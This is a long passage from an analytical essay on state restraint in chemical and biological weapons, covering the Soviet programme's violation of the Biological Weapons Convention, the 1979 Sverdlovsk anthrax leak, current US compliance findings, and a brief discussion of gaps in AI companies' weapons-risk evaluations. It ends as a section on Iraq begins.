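A weapons programme can kill people without any leader ordering an attack, through a worn seal, a thief or a looted depot. On this view, counting only deliberate attacks misses much of the danger, which grows with the number of programmes, how long they run and how secret they are.

The BWC may have made this worse. Malet (2012) describes the rivalry over biological weapons as a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself alarm the others. The treaty permitted defensive research, which studied the same pathogens as offensive work. Malet argues that superpowers and other states caught in the dilemma intensified their work after signing, just as genetic engineering became available.

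Such work is also hard to supervise. Koblentz's *Living Weapons* draws on the American, Soviet, Russian, South African and Iraqi programmes to argue that biological weapons hinder civilian oversight and make it harder for other states to assess the threat. A government that hides a laboratory from foreign inspectors will often also hide it from its own legislators and health officials, who might otherwise have asked about the filters.

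Governments have accidents even with weapons they badly want to keep safe. In a book review excerpted in Pandora Report, Koblentz puts the number of reported accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980 at 32. In the last of them, a technician in Arkansas dropped a socket wrench, which punctured a missile's fuel tank. The missile exploded eight hours later, and its warhead turned up more or less intact in a ditch 200 yards away. An escaped contagious germ would be harder to contain than a lost warhead because it can keep spreading.

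Terrorist groups can also get weapons from a state's programme. The Cipher Brief notes that some of Syria's chemical stocks were at sites that Islamic State had reportedly overrun. Comparing states with terrorists as separate dangers, as the restraint claim does, leaves out this risk.

The obvious reply is that there are fewer programmes to leak. Poor Toulabi writes that after the Cold War the number of states possessing chemical or biological weapons fell to its lowest since the First World War, and he considers the CWC an important cause. He also notes that Libya's long-suspected biological programme did not exist, and that Iraq had ended its programmes about a decade before the 2003 invasion. Because secrecy both hides real programmes and leads outsiders to suspect ones that don't exist, nobody can say with much confidence how large this danger is.

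### The same complaint about AI safety

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion article for TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI safety work focuses too narrowly on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", which leaves threats from states and organised terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's body for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson is a biosecurity specialist.

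Hersman and Nelson complain that some AI companies publish results on whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but not on whether the same models could help with a chemical or explosive attack. Those attacks involve different technical steps, so you can infer little about the others from a reassuring result on one. They also complain that companies lack the classified intelligence on what states and terrorist groups are attempting, while governments have that intelligence but lack the companies' knowledge of the models and data on suspicious users. They want joint teams with security clearances who can see both.

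They give no figures for how companies divide their effort, and a neglected threat is not necessarily a larger one. The companies also have a good reason to worry about amateurs, because a model that supplies missing expertise should help them more than it helps a state's trained scientists. But if hardly anyone studies what a state could do with a model, anyone confident that states are the smaller danger must be relying on beliefs about their intentions. O'Brien and Stein, who write about chemical weapons rather than AI, consider states the greater danger and call terrorist use "the far lesser threat".

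### Five points on which the camps part

The two camps make different predictions on five questions, and each question has one historical case that tests it best.

| Question | If deterrence and institutions restrain states | If the sceptics are right | Main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do treaties stop states building the weapons? | Governments that join close their programmes, and cheating is rare and small. | Governments give up what they no longer want and continue the rest in secret or as "defence". | The Soviet biological weapons programme |
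| Do programmes stay contained? | Governments fear a leak enough to prevent one, and fix the faults they find. | Secrecy makes accidents likelier and lets governments cover them up. | The 1979 Sverdlovsk leak |
| Does fear of retaliation deter use? | Even a brutal ruler spares an enemy who can hit back harder. | He attacks those who can't hit back, and spares others only while his survival doesn't depend on gas or gas would gain him little. | Iraq |
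| Can outsiders stop a government that has begun using them? | Credible threats and inspections end the attacks and remove the weapons. | The ruler surrenders what he can spare and starts again when he needs to. | Syria |
| Does deniability defeat punishment? | Investigators identify the culprit, and the penalties discourage another attempt. | Doubt delays and weakens the penalties, and the attacks continue. | Poisonings with VX, Novichok and epibatidine |

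The sceptics do not always agree. If a cornered ruler leaves his gas in storage, that counts against the view that rulers use such weapons when their hold on power is threatened, but it fits quite well with the view that the weapons are of little use. One violation does not settle the question for either side. An article in War on the Rocks argues that deterrence still works despite Syria's alleged continued attacks, and that the non-proliferation regime is not in danger of failing because of one country.

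Deniability also distorts the evidence on the other four questions, because an attack that nobody traces to a government never counts against that government. Hersman and Nelson warn that advanced AI can help people evade export controls and conceal their activities, which may make this problem worse.

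## Whether a treaty stopped the Soviet Union from building biological weapons

The Soviet Union negotiated the final wording of the BWC with the United States, signed it in April 1972, and for the next twenty years ran the largest known biological weapons programme. Soviet leaders appear to have ordered the programme's expansion at about the same time as they accepted the ban. They had at first opposed Britain's proposal for a separate ban on biological weapons, and Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates their change of position to 1971. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, a top-secret edict of the same year gave high priority to modern biotechnology for military purposes.

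Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade interviewing former weapons scientists for their 890-page history of the Soviet programme. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from that book, the work of the historian Anthony Rimmington, and a few defectors.

### A weapons programme inside a medical industry

The Soviet Union began working on germ weapons long before 1972. A secret decree set up the first programme in 1928, and in the late 1950s the government began building factories that made ordinary microbiological products in peacetime but could switch to weapons in a war. Rimmington considers those years pivotal because the military learned then to hide its production inside civilian industry, though Western scholars used to think that little happened in that period.

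In April 1974, two years after signing the treaty, the government founded Biopreparat on this model. It officially belonged to the civilian agency for the microbiological industry, and it did make medicines. But reserve generals and colonels ran it, and it took its orders from the Ministry of Defence.

Zilinskas reconstructs the programme's chain of command. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, usually left military questions to the defence ministry. Within the ministry, the General Staff decided which weapons to acquire, and its 15th Directorate ran the biological programme. Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor, headed the directorate until he retired in 1985. Biopreparat reported to the directorate and managed the part of the programme that was presented as civilian. The Military-Industrial Commission, a separate body, helped supply the programme.

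Estimates of the programme's size vary with what they include. Rimmington puts Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 to 40,000 and counts 40 facilities in 15 cities by 1988. In *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), Jonathan Tucker counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, or the ministries of health and agriculture. Estimates of the entire programme's staff run as high as 65,000. These figures probably overstate the number of weapons workers, since by the late 1980s Biopreparat also controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics.

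Nobody outside Russia knows how much the programme produced. The best figure is Leitenberg and Zilinskas's estimate that a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months during a war. We can infer little from it about how much the plant actually made.

### Why Soviet leaders expanded a programme they had agreed to ban

Any account of Soviet motives is partly guesswork. The documents are still secret, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. The scientists who did talk were not senior enough to have seen the decisions being made. Zilinskas makes up for the missing evidence with studies of how the Soviet Union chose its other weapons.

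Zilinskas attributes much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He seems to have decided that the government would pay for genetic engineering only if he presented it as a source of weapons. Former colleagues credited him with saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but that if you "offer one weapon", you'll get full support. Zilinskas isn't sure he said it. But nearly all the former weapons scientists the two historians interviewed considered him the most influential person behind the decision, and several said he had no personal interest in weapons.

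Smirnov needed Ovchinnikov as much as Ovchinnikov needed him. A faction in the Ministry of Defence thought that the old biological programme achieved little, and that growing Soviet nuclear strength made it unnecessary. The promise of new, engineered pathogens gave Smirnov an answer. So a scientist who wanted laboratories and a general who was trying to save his programme argued for the same thing, before a leader who paid little attention. (One senior general recalled that Brezhnev, the party leader, physically trembled when an exercise required him to decide about nuclear weapons.)

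This is a problem for the view that states lose interest in germ weapons once they have nuclear ones, because the sceptical faction in Moscow argued that nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary and lost the argument.

The second motive was a belief that the Americans were cheating. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and journalists watched its weapons being destroyed. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation round the former laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Every former scientist Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed remembered compulsory briefings at which the KGB, the security service, told them that the American programme was continuing and that the Soviet Union had to do the same.

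It is hard to say how many people believed this. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth, but he also describes a military intelligence service that routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get money. This was not a pure security dilemma, because some of the people spreading the fear in Moscow probably knew it was unfounded, though many of those who acted on it did not.

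The United States may have made this worse. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the two historians' finding that in the late 1960s the United States ran a secret deception campaign, which falsely implied that it had a hidden biological programme. They call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". They believe that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so, and that the error may have caused a "massive expansion", according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

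The BWC had no inspectors. Inspectors would have made Soviet cheating riskier, and Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among the six factors behind the decision. They could also have given Soviet officers who doubted the KGB's story some evidence against it.

Secrecy also meant that the weapons could not deter an attack, because an enemy cannot fear retaliation with a weapon it doesn't know about. In 1938 Marshal Voroshilov, the defence commissar, announced that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to answer gas and germs in kind. After 1972 no Soviet leader could say this, and surprise became the weapons' main advantage. A country that trusts the treaty has less reason to prepare its defences, so a violator's weapons would do more damage than they would without a treaty. Without verification, a ban can therefore make cheating more attractive.

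The treaty did not cause the programme, because the Soviet Union had decided to expand it before the treaty. At worst, the treaty failed to stop a plan already under way and helped hide it from the people it threatened.

### What the defectors knew

The United States suspected the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme long before it had a witness. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes a 1984 report in which the US government made that accusation. But the accusation came from a Cold War rival, and the Soviet Union could deny it.

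The first insider to reach the West was Vladimir Pasechnik. In 1974 a general invited him to found a biotechnology institute in Leningrad, with as much money as he wanted, and told him it would develop vaccines. The laboratory opened in 1981, and over the next two years he worked out that he was part of a weapons programme. In 1989, on a business trip to France, he went to the British embassy in Paris. He told the British that the programme was about ten times as large as they had suspected.

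Pasechnik later said that thinking about the work kept him awake at night. The taboo on germ weapons influenced him, though apparently not the General Staff, and his defection did more to expose the programme than anything in the treaty. However, he defected 17 years after the treaty was signed, and his defection depended on his conscience and a rare permission to travel.

Kanatzhan Alibekov, who now calls himself Ken Alibek, arrived in the United States in 1992. He had been Biopreparat's first deputy director since 1988, and he confirmed Pasechnik's account of its scale. His memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), is vivid and has probably shaped the public's idea of the programme more than any other book. It is strongest on what he managed himself. Several of his other claims are doubtful or hard to check:

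- Alibek suggests that the Red Army deliberately spread tularaemia, a bacterial disease, among German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. The historian Erhard Geissler and others reject this. The disease was common in the region, there had been outbreaks in 1938 and the previous winter, and civilians were already ill when the Germans arrived. Neither army's records mention an attack.
- He claims that the military institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow, could produce smallpox virus for weapons. No other source has corroborated this.
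- He says that Soviet leaders from Brezhnev to Gorbachev personally authorised the banned work, and that Gorbachev ordered mobile production plants to keep inspectors from finding it. Rimmington agrees that Biopreparat grew under Gorbachev. But Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top, so Alibek may have been reporting what others told him.

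Of these claims, the Stalingrad one matters most to whether states show restraint, because if it were true, the Soviet Union would have used a biological weapon in war. That would also change how the rest of its record looks. The present evidence does not justify counting the claim.

Evidence other than Alibek's account also shows that the programme existed. Pasechnik described it independently, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

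### Inspections that reached everything except the army

After Pasechnik defected, Margaret Thatcher and George Bush pressed Gorbachev to let British and American experts in. In January 1991 a team visited four sites and found production tanks scrubbed sterile and laboratories emptied of equipment. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted that they had been working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

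In April 1992 Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive research and the closure of the test sites. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement that set up the "trilateral process", a series of visits outside the Biological Weapons Convention. Western experts could ask to see a whole facility, take samples, interview the staff and record the visit on tape.

David Kelly, a British inspector, reported that the plants visited at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk all showed signs of biological weapons work since the treaty came into force, including large-scale production in buildings hardened against attack and space for weapon-filling lines. The inspectors had a defector's information to guide them. Their visits show that inspectors who know where to look and can see the whole building can find a good deal even after the owners have had time to clean up, though the British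 officials who drafted the BWC were probably right that no verification system could be fully effective.

The process collapsed because the Ministry of Defence never opened the military institutes to the foreigners. Zilinskas writes that the ministry undermined Yeltsin's attempt to close the programme by keeping its laboratories running and their work secret, and the joint history says that officials did not obey his decree. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, the government withdrew the admission, and it has since maintained that the Soviet Union only ever did defensive research.

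In 1992 President Yeltsin wanted to give up Russia's biological weapons, or at least said so, but the generals who held them wanted to keep them. A threat or a promise made to Yeltsin could change the generals' behaviour only if he controlled them, and here he apparently did not. Most arguments about deterrence leave out this kind of division because they treat a state as one actor that weighs costs and benefits.

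### What the violation cost

For a long time, the Soviet Union faced almost no consequences for breaking the treaty. No state took the case to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. When proof came, Britain and the United States used it to ask for visits, and they kept working with Gorbachev and then Yeltsin on matters they probably considered more urgent. In the 1990s the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet laboratories. That was sensible, because unguarded pathogens in a bankrupt country are a danger to everyone, but it would not have frightened a government wondering whether to cheat.

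The U.S. State Department (2025) writes in its report on other countries' compliance with arms treaties that it has imposed a range of sanctions over Russia's chemical and biological weapons activities. Those it announced on 1 May 2024, 52 years after the Soviet Union signed the BWC, covered three government bodies linked to the programmes and four companies that supported them. Since the sanctions cover both kinds of weapon, nobody can tell how much of the penalty is for the biological part.

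Soviet leaders therefore had little to fear. They wrongly thought exposure was unlikely. They may also have expected it to bring no serious punishment, and it brought none while the Soviet Union existed.

### Why no confirmed attack followed

There is no confirmed case of the Soviet Union using biological weapons to kill on a large scale. Those who argue that states show restraint can fairly say that this is what counts, but whether the case supports them depends on why no attack occurred.

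Nuclear deterrence is one possible explanation. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked every former weapons scientist they met how the military meant to use the weapons. None had seen the plans, so their answers, which Zilinskas sets out, were educated guesses. The scientists thought the General Staff had no plans for small-scale use on the battlefield. They thought the weapons would have mattered most during or after a nuclear war with the United States, when they could spread disease among the survivors. Many named China as the target, because nuclear weapons alone might not offset its enormous population. The scientists also thought the Soviet Union would probably not have used the weapons in purely conventional wars.

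If this is right, whatever prevented a nuclear war also prevented a biological one. That is evidence for nuclear deterrence, which offers no reassurance to a country without nuclear weapons or an ally that has them. Preparing to infect the survivors of a nuclear war is also evidence of bad intentions, because a government that does so has no objection in principle to mass killing.

The explanation from doctrine, that Soviet generals regarded such weapons as a last resort or a means of reply, rests on evidence about chemical weapons. General Danilevich, a senior strategist, said after the Cold War that chemical weapons were a secondary means of war, for retaliation only. He was one of a group of planners whose interviews fill two volumes, and Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" appear in neither. So nobody can say with any confidence what the doctrine for biological weapons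 was.

Luck probably played a part too. The Soviet Union fought no other great power during the roughly twenty years that the expanded programme existed. It had come fairly close just before, in 1969, when its troops clashed with China's on the border and Soviet officials began asking foreigners how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. If that crisis had come fifteen years later, the generals could have considered using a much larger biological arsenal.

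A better test of restraint is how Moscow treated people who could not retaliate in kind, such as the guerrillas it fought in Afghanistan in the 1980s. The accusation in the 1984 American report that Moscow was involved in using toxins as weapons remains disputed, and no one has confirmed a biological attack in Afghanistan. The lack of a confirmed attack is only modest evidence of restraint, because a weapon that takes days to work and may infect the attacker's own soldiers is not much use against small bands in the mountains.

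### Accusations that nobody can settle

The U.S. State Department's April 2025 report, which covers 2024, accuses two members of the Biological Weapons Convention of having offensive programmes and raises concerns about two more.

| State | Joined the BWC | American finding |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1975, as the Soviet Union | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty |
| North Korea | 1987 | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty |
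| China | 1984 | Had a programme until at least the late 1980s and has not shown that it destroyed it; recent military research on toxins raises concern |
| Iran | 1973 | Has not given up its intention to research offensive weapons; whether its leaders have ordered officials to keep that option open is unknown |

If the findings are correct, China continued its programme for several years after joining the treaty, and North Korea never stopped. According to the report, China could probably also use publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. It would not need to steal these tools, since they are already public.

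The U.S. State Department claims that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce and use biological weapons for a range of military purposes. Its most concrete evidence is that Russia is spending millions of dollars on renovating a Ministry of Defence institute at Sergiev Posad, work that continued in 2024. This is the institute that Alibek said could make smallpox for weapons, when the town was called Zagorsk. The department also notes that Russia has never mentioned its military sites in the yearly declarations that BWC members exchange, and has made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme.

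None of this proves that Russia is making weapons. A country that wanted only vaccines and protective equipment would also need to renovate an old virus laboratory. The secrecy is harder to excuse, but armies keep many lawful things secret. The unclassified report gives very little of the evidence behind its judgements, and Arms Control Today reported the same charge as early as 2005. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more careful in 2012. In the passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, they call the position "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" and say that Russia may have kept parts of an offensive programme, but that outsiders do not know what happens in the three military institutes.

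Western intelligence was too suspicious of Iraq and Libya, but before Pasechnik defected it underestimated the Soviet programme by a factor of ten. The history of Sergiev Posad is a good reason for suspicion, since the same ministry has always run the institute there and has never let a foreign inspector in. From this record, I think some prohibited work is more likely than not, but the public evidence can't support anything as definite as the American finding.

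Russia denies all of it. When the American report of 2021 repeated the charge, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that it lacked any conclusive evidence and dismissed it as "information noise" (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*). But in 2012 the defence minister told Putin, at a public meeting, of a plan to develop weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones. Zilinskas and Mauger (2018) report that the government deleted the remark from the transcript after people in Russia and abroad expressed concern. The remark is weak evidence of a programme, although it is hard to imagine a genetic weapon that would comply with the BWC.

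Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Moscow has itself claimed that laboratories there used American money to work on components of biological weapons. In *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, General Alexey Rtishchev argues that the laboratories must have had a military purpose because the germs they kept do not match Ukraine's main health problems, such as tuberculosis and diphtheria. This inference is weak, because his own list of suspicious projects includes tick-borne encephalitis and African swine fever, which doctors and vets have ordinary reasons to study.

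Ukraine denies the claims, and the UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about any such violation, according to *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. That November the Security Council rejected a Russian resolution for an investigation. The report adds that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing head of US national intelligence, released material describing about 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. The treaty permits such research for peaceful purposes, so the number of laboratories does not show whether the research violated it.

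The KGB's briefings in the 1970s were false, but some of the people who heard them went on to build weapons in response. Russian military scientists who believe the present claims about Ukraine have the same reason to do so, even if the Russian officials making them do not believe them. The BWC still has no inspectors who could show those scientists that the claims are false.

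## What the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak shows about accidents

In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin, more rarely by eating or inhaling its spores, and they do not pass it to one another. No one has confirmed a Soviet attack with biological weapons, but the leak is evidence on whether states keep control of them.

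### An epidemic blamed on meat

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, is 1,400 km east of Moscow and had 1.2 million people at the time. The best account of the outbreak is *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). Matthew Meselson was a Harvard biologist who had long argued for a ban on biological weapons, and Jeanne Guillemin was a sociologist.

The first known patient fell ill on 4 April, and the last in mid-May. Laboratory tests identified anthrax on 11 April. Health teams gave antibiotics to patients' families, disinfected their kitchens and tested their meat. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and officials at road checkpoints burned uninspected meat coming from the south. Clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible.

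The Soviet government blamed infected meat for the outbreak. In 1988 Soviet doctors told American specialists that there had been 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and that all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. The explanation was somewhat plausible, because livestock in the region had carried anthrax since before the 1917 revolution and sheep south of the city died of it that April.

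American intelligence was unsure at first. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, includes a CIA report from October 1979 on an émigré's rumour of 40 to 60 deaths. The agency thought this was too little to go on. Early in 1980 a Russian émigré paper in Frankfurt published more details. Analysts then re-examined satellite images from the previous spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military base in the south of the city. In a memorandum from about that time, the CIA called the evidence of a weapons accident circumstantial but "compelling". The Soviet news agency Tass answered such accusations with an article called "A Germ of Lying".

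### Why Meselson doubted the American account

When the CIA asked Meselson for help in 1980, he was puzzled by how long the outbreak had lasted. New cases had appeared for six weeks, even though a cloud of spores soon disperses and the textbooks said that people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within days.

The CIA's analysts explained this by proposing two waves of illness, in which people first inhaled the spores and others later ate cattle that had picked up spores from the ground. In *Corrections and comments on text from Bill Broad*, a letter to a journalist, Meselson (2001) recalls objecting that a second wave should have produced many intestinal cases, but the CIA's informants had reported none. The informants may have been unable to tell the two forms of the disease apart, but in that case their reports of inhaled anthrax were worthless too.

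Meselson had other reasons for doubt. An American physicist living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies had accused Soviet allies of spraying toxins in Southeast Asia, a charge he helped to discredit.

During the 1980s he leaned towards the Soviet version. According to a declassified State Department cable of September 1986, he doubted that the American study of 1980 had been thorough and was not satisfied with the Soviet explanation either, but felt that it "seemed to hang together". The officials commented that he had failed to press Moscow on "tough questions". In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the available evidence pointed to infected meat. In his letter he complains that journalists drop the word "available", and says that he had asked for years to visit the city and check. Both points seem fair, but he accepts that the explanation he had found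 plausible was entirely wrong.

In Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he describes an important clue he had seen at the start. When he looked up the villages where a Soviet veterinary journal had reported animal deaths, he found that four of them lay in a straight line, which he thought might be because of a road.

### Putting the victims on a map

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team relied on a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. They also used gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and some surviving hospital lists. Guillemin directed interviews covering 43 of the dead and nine survivors, mainly to find out where each had been in the days before falling ill.

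The team then marked on a map where each patient had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. It placed most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at their homes. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, some of whom had survived. It placed 60 of them within a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three of the other six had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them into the strip.

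The leak can be dated because five patients who neither lived nor worked in that part of the city had attended army reserve classes at the base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, so if these patients inhaled the spores at the base, the leak happened no earlier than that day. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April. According to weather records from the city's airport, the only day between those dates when the wind blew along the strip was 2 April, from before dawn until evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the readings showed a wind from that direction.

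Livestock died of anthrax in six villages along an extension of the same line, the farthest 50 km from the base. The earliest animal death with a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, a day after the first person fell ill, although Soviet doctors had dated the animal outbreak from late March, which would have given people time to eat the meat. Infected meat also goes wherever traders and shoppers take it, so it is very unlikely to produce cases in a narrow line downwind of a laboratory.

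The six weeks that had troubled Meselson in 1980 still needed explaining. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, most fell ill well after the textbook incubation period, commonly after nine or ten days and in one case after about six weeks. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores can survive in the lungs for that long. The textbook period was too short, and Meselson had been right about how clouds behave. Meselson and colleagues could not explain why none of the patients with inhaled anthrax was younger than 24.

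Published death tolls differ partly because some writers use the government's list of 68 names and others use the study's total of 66. The researchers removed three people from the list because a new examination of their tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man whose autopsy did. The 66 deaths and 11 survivors make 77 documented cases. The true number of cases was probably higher, because survivors are harder to trace than people who died. *The sepsis model*, a medical review, cites an estimate of about 250 cases and 100 deaths.

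### What the autopsies and the genome add

The KGB took the hospital records, but tissue samples survived. *Does Bacillus anthracis Lethal Toxin Directly Depress Myocardial Function?*, another medical review, describes the findings from 41 of the dead. The lymph nodes in the middle of the chest had extensive bacteria, bleeding and swelling, which is typical of inhaled anthrax. The autopsies therefore refute the claim that the victims died of intestinal anthrax, though they cannot show where the spores came from. This evidence does not depend on relatives' memories of where the victims had been.

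Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered the bacterium's DNA from two of the victims. It was an ordinary natural strain with no sign of genetic engineering. They suggest that the weapons programme had picked a suitable strain from nature and altered it as little as possible. The genome alone would fit a natural outbreak equally well, so the case for a leak from the base still rests on where the victims were and the direction of the wind.

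Earlier tests on other victims had found signs of more than one strain, and the two genomes do not rule out a mixture. A mixture would be consistent with a leak, since a laboratory may well hold several strains. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior Russian defence official, cited the earlier tests to deny that the military was responsible. He asked how one exploding bomb could have contained four strains, but a leak does not require a bomb.

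### What is known and what is only claimed

It is well established that anthrax spores escaped into the air from Compound 19, almost certainly on 2 April 1979, and killed dozens of people. That this was an accident is an inference, though a safe one, because nobody has suggested a credible reason for the Soviet army to attack its own city. (Yevstigneyev said that his computer analysis favoured sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute.)

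The cause of the leak is less certain. According to Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*, Ken Alibek, the defector from Biopreparat, said that workers forgot to replace an exhaust filter. A retired general told the newspaper Izvestiya in 1991 that someone had arrived early and started work without switching the filters on. Alibek may have been repeating what others told him, since he came from the nominally civilian side of the programme and Compound 19 belonged to the military. Meselson told Statecraft that he did not know whether the filter story was true.

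Alibek also said that if the wind had blown towards the city, the deaths could have been in the hundreds of thousands. This looks far too high. Meselson and colleagues estimate that 1 to 2 per cent of the workers at a ceramics factory in the path of the cloud fell ill. The same rate among all 1.2 million people in Sverdlovsk would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and the cloud was too narrow to cover the whole city. People closer to the base might have fared worse than the factory workers, and a different wind could have killed many more people, but nobody has shown that it would have killed hundreds of thousands.

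The 1994 study also did not establish what the laboratory was doing. Officials there said they had been working on a vaccine. Given what defectors and inspectors later revealed about the Soviet programme, weapons work is much more likely. But scientists in the 1980s could fairly point out that the BWC allowed defensive research on anthrax, so even proof of a leak would not have proved a violation.

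### Why deterrence could not prevent it

Nobody decided to release anthrax over Sverdlovsk, so even a credible threat to retaliate for a biological attack could not have deterred the release. A threat could have prevented the leak only by influencing earlier decisions, such as whether to have the programme or put dangerous work in a large city.

Fear of punishment can make an accident worse by giving people a reason to hide it. A government that admits to a leak also draws attention to its banned work, and an officer who reports one risks punishment by his superiors. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, write that staff at Compound 19 had raised concerns about clogged filters and neglected maintenance before the leak. Senior officers heard about the leak, but nobody told city officials or the Ministry of Defence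 in Moscow. Meselson suspects that the lie began at the base, because its commander would not have wanted to report that he had killed dozens of Soviet citizens.

The city's doctors therefore had to identify the disease themselves, which took until 11 April, nine days after the release. According to case records compiled by Meselson's team, 21 people had died by the end of that day, 41 died later, and four died on unknown dates. Nobody can say how many of the 41 an early warning would have saved, but most of them probably had no symptoms on 3 April, when doctors could have begun giving antibiotics to everyone downwind. Because of the meat story, health teams instead looked for the source in people's kitchens.

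The Soviet military also kept secrets from other parts of the government. Meselson recalls that when the foreign ministry once had to declare the location of Compound 19 under the BWC's information exchange, the Ministry of Defence would not disclose it. A Soviet diplomat asked Meselson for the coordinates, and he supplied them from an American map.

The government kept up its denial until 1992. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, was by then Russia's president. That February he told President Bush that the American accusations were correct, and in May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause". He added that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, had arranged for the anthrax facilities to be scrapped, but that the laboratories had moved to another region. Wampler and Blanton report that production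 went to Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan. Soviet leaders seem to have decided to make anthrax farther from a big city rather than stop making it.

The admission did not end the dispute. Yevstigneyev's denial came six years later. *US Analyses of 1979 Sverdlovsk Anthrax Release Disputed* (2001), an American translation of a Russian text, still argues that a single release cannot have caused a six-week epidemic. Meselson himself raised that objection in 1980.

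### What one accident can say about rates

The Sverdlovsk leak shows that a powerful state can lose control of a biological agent even when it has every reason to contain it, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose that a weapons programme has one known disaster in twenty years, and that such disasters happen at random. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate would then run from about one disaster every 800 years to one every three and a half years. That range also assumes that outsiders know of every disaster, but they might not have learned of a leak in an empty part of Kazakhstan if it killed nobody.

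Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported leaks from laboratories between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 caused illness in the surrounding community and 29 caused deaths. Several of the best-known cases came from civilian work. In 1955, the American company Cutter Laboratories sold polio vaccine containing live virus, which paralysed 164 people and killed 10. Accidents therefore also happen outside weapons programmes and dictatorships.

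The American authorities had the Cutter vaccine withdrawn within about two weeks, whereas Moscow took thirteen years to admit to the anthrax leak. The United States was not fully open either, since a report on similar cases linked to another company's vaccine stayed confidential. The contrast supports the sceptics' view that secrecy helps governments cover up accidents, but it does not show that secrecy makes accidents more likely. To test that, researchers would need to know how many secret and open laboratories there were and how often each kind leaked, and secret laboratories are less likely to report their leaks.

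## Whether fear of retaliation stopped Iraq

Iraq's chemical attacks were deliberate, unlike the Sverdlovsk leak, and all happened under one ruler. This makes them the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the history of these weapons. Between 1983 and 1991, Saddam Hussein's forces used gas on Iranian soldiers, Kurdish villagers and Shia rebels. In January and February 1991, they also fought an American-led coalition and fired missiles at Israel, but did not use gas against either.

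Of these opponents, only the coalition and Israel could have retaliated with something worse than gas. Fear of retaliation may therefore have stopped Saddam, but the opponents also differed in other ways, and people who have studied his captured records disagree about what held him back.

### Gas against the Iranian army

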